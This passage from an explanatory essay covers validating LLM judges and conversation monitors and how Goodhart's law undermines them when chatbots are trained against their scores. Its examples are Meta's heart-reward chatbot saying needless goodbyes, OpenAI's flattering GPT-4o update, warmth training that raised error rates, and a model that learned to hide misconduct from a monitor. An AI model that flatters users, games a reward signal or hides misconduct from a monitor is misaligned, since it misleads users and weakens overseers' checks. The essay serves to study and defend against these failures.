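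Moving the cutoff can also greatly change a published accuracy score. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert's ratings with crowdworkers' ratings of whether a reply would make someone feel accepted. They used F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found. On the same ratings, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 percent depending on where they split the seven-point scale into two categories. It was 16.4 percent when they required the exact rating to match.

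### LLM judges and human experts

This whole procedure applies to both cue counts and LLM judges, though they tend to fail in different ways. A cue count is consistent and takes little compute, and anyone can check why a conversation received its score, but it leaves out most of what makes conduct appropriate. An LLM judge can use the context and apply a written definition, but its scores can also reflect preferences that its prompt does not mention.

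In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) tested four LLM judges on mental-health support, where mistakes could do real harm. They took 1,000 requests for support, each with one human reply and replies from nine language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and the four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The experts did not know who or what had written each reply, and the team excluded judges' ratings of their own replies.

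Badawi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. The version in this table measures consistency, so it ignores any constant tendency to rate too high or too low. The ranges cover the four judges:

| Quality | Consistency with experts | Average difference from experts, in points | Gap between the best and worst models, by expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
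| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.77 | 1.44 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to 0.46 | 1.44 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.75 | 1.52 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.03 to 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.05 to 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.50 |

The four judges were good at ranking the models for guidance, informativeness and empathy, but all of them overrated empathy by more than half a point. Counting that overrating as disagreement lowered their agreement on empathy to between 0.29 and 0.50. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to LLM judges, separates systematic errors from random ones. The overrating of empathy is systematic, so averaging the judges' scores would not remove it, though subtracting a fixed amount might.

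Agreement on safety and relevance was much weaker. For safety, this may partly be because the experts' averages for the nine models were all between 4.46 and 4.96, leaving little difference to detect. That explanation works less well for relevance, because the models differed about as much in relevance as in understanding. Yet three of the four judges reached 0.79 or higher on understanding, and none exceeded 0.73 on relevance. The results don't show that these judges can pick out unsafe replies. Kumar and colleagues' LLM judge had a similar weakness, with its lowest agreement on whether a reply was dismissive.

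Even the high figures describe rankings of nine models, each averaged over many conversations, whereas a monitor usually has to judge one conversation at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a consistency of 0.92 for informativeness, and its average was within 0.1 points of the experts'. But its mean squared error was 0.83, or a typical error of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. These errors must be in individual replies, since they almost disappear in the averages.

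The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only nine models. The 95 percent interval for Gemini's consistency on relevance runs from 0.01 to 0.77. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these judges, and the replies were all single turns in English. A company would therefore need to repeat the test with its own judge and conversations.

### Biases toward length, style and tone

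Contreras cites research showing that LLM judges can favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from the same model as the judge. Verbosity ratings can reasonably follow word count, as they did for Contreras's judges, but tact ratings should not.

Developers commonly respond by using several judges, checking that they agree, and reversing the order of the answers. Contreras points out that these steps address differences among judges but cannot remove a bias they all share. Controlling for obvious features may not be enough either. Contreras tentatively found that judges agreed with models' self-descriptions of responsiveness more closely than people did, and this result held after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

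A confident tone is harder to control for because it is sometimes justified. "The fee is $25" is a better answer than "I think the fee is $25, but please check" if the chatbot has the current price list, and a worse one if it is guessing. The bank can test a judge with this edited pair by providing both answers with the price list, then again with a note that the list is out of date. A judge that picks the confident answer both times is rewarding the tone. The bank can test style similarly by adding headings or warmer phrasing to answers without changing their content.

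### Can anyone validate a contested idea?

One might object that validating a monitor wrongly assumes people agree about what is appropriate. Users and outsiders disagreed about flattering advice far more than careless rating could explain. If there is no agreed quality to measure, a validation study only makes one group's opinion look scientific.

Cronbach and Meehl anticipated part of this objection. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that test developers must state their theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. Someone who rejects the theory cannot accept the validation and has to validate the test again for their own meaning of the term.

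Jacobs and Wallach reach a similar position on fairness, which they call an essentially contested construct because people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Some researchers think people must agree on a single meaning before anyone can claim that a measure is valid. Jacobs and Wallach find it more practical to state which meaning a measure uses, since people want to measure contested things anyway. Disagreements about which meaning is right are then about values, and they argue that people should debate them openly, because those affected are less able to take part when the choice is built into a formula.

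On this view, a company can claim validity for a stated community, role and use. Shepard (2016) argues that researchers should organize validation around particular uses. The bank might claim that its score predicts how appropriate recently bereaved US customers find the chatbot's conduct for a bank, and that the score is accurate enough to use for choosing conversations for human review. Someone who thinks counselors should judge what is appropriate can still check that claim.

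This reply is convincing, but narrowing the claim also limits how the score can be used. Evidence about bereaved customers doesn't support using the score on a comedy app, in another country, or to decide which employees to dismiss. A company could also choose whichever community was easiest to please, run an excellent study, and then advertise an "appropriateness score" without mentioning whose judgment it reflects.

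Even within a well-defined community, an average rating can describe a standard that few people hold if members disagree widely about which replies are appropriate. The bank might find that half of its bereaved customers want a chatbot to offer condolences and half want it to deal with the account and say nothing more. A single score would then misjudge many of the replies to one group or the other. The bank could instead validate a separate score for each group, or have the chatbot ask customers which they prefer.

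## What happens when a system is optimized against its cues

A validation study tests a monitor on conversations from a chatbot that nobody has trained to score well on it. If the monitor does well, the developer may use its scores to train the chatbot or to choose which version to release. Both uses optimize the chatbot against the monitor, which can weaken the relation the study found between score and conduct.

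This problem goes by the name of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. A later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

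| Variant | How the measure fails | Example from a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing a lucky error in the score. | A company sends the draft with the highest friendliness score, and part of that draft's lead is chance. |
| Extremal | Optimization reaches values at which the old relation no longer holds. | Users rate replies with one apology above replies with none, so a developer trains for apologies and gets replies with nine. |
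| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing the thing that made it informative. | Satisfied customers say "thanks" and the chatbot answers "You're welcome", so a developer adds "You're welcome" to every reply. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the score. | A cashier whose headset counts thank-yous, as Burger King's does, says "thank you" to an empty drive-thru lane. |

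The cashier's trick resembles a story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell about colonial India, where officials supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A language model can do something similar without planning to, because training makes it more likely to write whatever scored well before.

Answer length is a common example of the causal variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training against that model then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

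### Choosing the best of 100 replies

The regressional variant is the mildest, and simple arithmetic shows how much it costs. Suppose that a reply's score is its quality plus random noise:

score = quality + noise

In a simple model, a draft's score is its quality plus random noise. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and correlates with quality at 0.71. If a chatbot writes 100 drafts and sends the one with the highest score, that draft will be on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. Quality and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of that 3.5 is noise, and the draft's expected quality is about 1.8.

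The score exaggerates a real improvement. On average, a perfect judge of quality would have picked a draft at 2.5, and a random choice would have given one at 0. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it, here by half. With a weaker monitor, whose scores correlated with quality at only 0.3, the top-scoring of 100 drafts would have an expected quality of 0.75.

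The result changes if a draft can contain many cues without good conduct. Suppose one draft in 100 is mostly thanks and good wishes. Such a draft scores 10, more than an ordinary draft is ever likely to reach, but its quality is −1. The other 99 percent follow the same pattern as before.

| Drafts to choose from | Score, ordinary drafts only | Quality, ordinary drafts only | Score, with padded drafts | Quality, with padded drafts |
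|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.0 | −1.0 |

With 10 drafts, usually none is padded, and selection helps. With 100, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is padded, and a padded draft always scores highest. With 1,000, a padded draft is almost always selected. The average score rises at every step, so a developer who watched only the score would conclude that choosing from more drafts was better.

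*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result mathematically. When errors in the score follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. When very large errors are common enough, quality and score become negatively correlated among the highest scores. A correlation measured in an ordinary sample may not reveal this. In the example, a validation sample of 50 replies would have a 61 percent chance of containing no padded replies.

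Training can do more damage than choosing among drafts. If only one reply in 100 is padded but padded replies score well, training soon makes them more common.

### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Meta trained a chatbot on a score that had predicted users' behavior very well. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message to leave a heart, and about one message in 1,000 receives one. The team chose hearts partly because they were correlated with users returning. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up ratings.

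The team trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict whether a message would get one. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. For each version, they averaged the predicted scores on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high.

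Next, the team trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight training gave to predicted hearts. Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
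| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. Both became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, although their replies were about the same length. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and in the high-scoring reply it said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn.

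"Bye" had been a valid cue. Messages containing it were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. This is an example of the causal variant because saying goodbye does not make a conversation pleasant. A goodbye is even rude when the user has just said hello.

The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28 percent gain in hearts. If messages with "bye" still earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase hearts by only about 2 percent. Han and colleagues think the more positive tone explains much of the rest. The biggest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may well be an improvement. "Bye" was easy to notice because a program could count it. A cheerful reply that left out something the user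 needed would be harder to find, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

Hearts rose after training, as the reward model had predicted, so the model had not simply stopped working. Instead, the link between hearts and the things they were supposed to stand for had weakened. The ten earlier versions differed for reasons unrelated to hearts, so a general improvement could raise hearts and helpfulness together, and Han and colleagues found that it usually did. The three later versions differed only in how hard training had pushed for hearts, and among them hearts and helpfulness moved in opposite directions. The correlation of 0.95 could not show this because none of the ten versions behind it had been trained to earn hearts.

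Reward models often learn surface cues from their training data without anyone specifying them, as Meta's did with goodbyes. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on two collections of human preferences and tested them on pairs of replies they had not been trained on. The models relied too heavily on simple features such as length and whether the reply complied with the request. In one collection, they also favored the style of particular chatbots that raters had tended to like. A company can therefore train a model on surface cues without having listed them.

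### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. That fits the experiments in which people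 rated flattering advice more highly. But OpenAI did not report results from removing one change at a time, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

OpenAI's reviews did not stop the release. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

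The live test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating used for the new reward. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on a test of that approval. The expert testers' doubts were vaguer, but the new reward did not come from their ratings. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when live tests look good.

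### Training for warmth

Hearts and thumbs-up ratings reward many qualities at once. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only warmth. They took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the replies to be warmer while aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. The rewritten replies used more validating language, expressions of empathy and words such as "we". People rated the trained models as warmer than the originals.

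The trained models also made more mistakes. Across four sets of questions with known answers, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. When the user also expressed sadness, the average increase was 11.9 points, and when the user stated a wrong belief, it was 11 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the four averages and presumably describes particular models or conditions.)

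The Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models say this is a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". A monitor that counted warm phrases would record this as an improvement. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge would also miss the problem in most of the warmer models, since only the smallest did clearly worse on either.

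To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions did about as well as the original models or better.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this interpretation, arguing that the comparison needs a baseline trained on the same data with the tone unchanged. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from a similar source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites.

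With that baseline, accuracy on the common-falsehood, trivia and medical questions fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the three models, compared with 5.9 points with warm rewrites. Most of the loss on these questions therefore seems to come from the training data, not the warmth. But these questions contained no emotional messages, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effect when users expressed sadness.

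Shi and colleagues also built a smaller set of examples that matched the tests more closely. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone suited the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. The table shows scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure:

| Model | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone matched to the task |
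|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three models did worse with uniform warmth than with a matched tone, though warmth may not explain most factual errors.

### Excess politeness and a weak judge

Training can also produce polite phrases when the scoring criteria do not mention politeness. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write the next line of everyday conversations. The same small model was also used as a judge, scoring each line on how closely it matched the meaning of the real line and how much of the real line's information it included.

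The judge's scores rose throughout training, while the lines became less human. Two people compared each model's lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's line 36.5 percent of the time, and never preferred a line from the models trained on the judge's scores. Those models wrote long, accommodating, excessively polite replies full of reassurance. They also repeated earlier lines and put several alternative replies in parentheses.

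A model trained directly on what people had said reached 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if its lines were as good as theirs. The better target produced a real improvement, so optimization itself was not the problem.

### Rewarding a lawyerly style

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, openly rewarded surface cues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and scored each answer on its citations, legal jargon and length, with no extra reward for being correct. On 320 new questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent.

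The share of the model's replies that ended with a clear yes or no fell from 90 percent before training to 10.9 percent afterward. The reward favored replies longer than the limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), so the limit may have cut off the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned tendency not to commit to an answer. Testing the model with a higher limit would help.

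The experiment is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than Meta's, because the score had little relation to correctness in the first place. It is more useful as a warning about monitors. Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate score to detect empty legal style, but it depended mostly on length, which the training also rewarded. After training, nearly every reply scored close to the maximum, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

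### When optimization helps

A higher cue score can reflect better conduct. If a bank trains its chatbot to acknowledge a death before asking for documents, its replies will contain more condolences, and bereaved customers may be right to rate them more highly. Warmth and safety can also improve together. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports safety gains in models whose language also became warmer, with a modest loss of general knowledge.

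Moderate optimization may keep much of the benefit with less loss of helpfulness. Meta's moderate version gained 2.4 percent in hearts for each 1 percent lost in helpfulness. Moving from the moderate to the aggressive version gained only about 1.5 percent in hearts for each further 1 percent lost. This comparison is rough, because the 95 percent interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7 to 18.7 percent. Even a little training can do harm. In the legal experiment, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of 476.

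### Remedies

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that some distortion is unavoidable, so a developer can limit gaming but not rule it out.

The simplest precaution is to keep the monitor out of training. Its score then remains a partly independent check, provided the training reward does not depend on the same cues. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide misconduct instead of stopping it, a risk that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) discusses more generally. Even when the monitor is kept out of training, a company that builds 20 versions and releases the highest-scoring one is still selecting for the monitor's errors.

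New human ratings can show whether conduct improved along with the score. The raters should not know which version they are judging, and the training reward should not have been based on their earlier ratings. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a company needs about 880 rated conversations per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 points. About 140 per version are enough for a drop of 0.5 points.

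A stronger judge should be harder to fool. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks their models had learned worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. But they had not trained any model against Claude, so the result does not show that Claude would resist tricks developed against it.

Penalties work best when the developer knows what to penalize. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some simple tricks and added a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared. If Meta penalized "bye", its model might write "take care" instead. Han and colleagues suggest the broader rule of rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. A cheerful goodbye could then no longer make up for an unhelpful reply, although the model could learn to exploit the helpfulness score too.

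Developers could also change the measures from time to time. None of these experiments tested that, and it would help only if the measures had different weaknesses. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings one month and hearts the next could learn to score well on both by flattering users. Alternating user ratings with checks by pharmacists or bereavement counselors would make flattery a less reliable way to score well.
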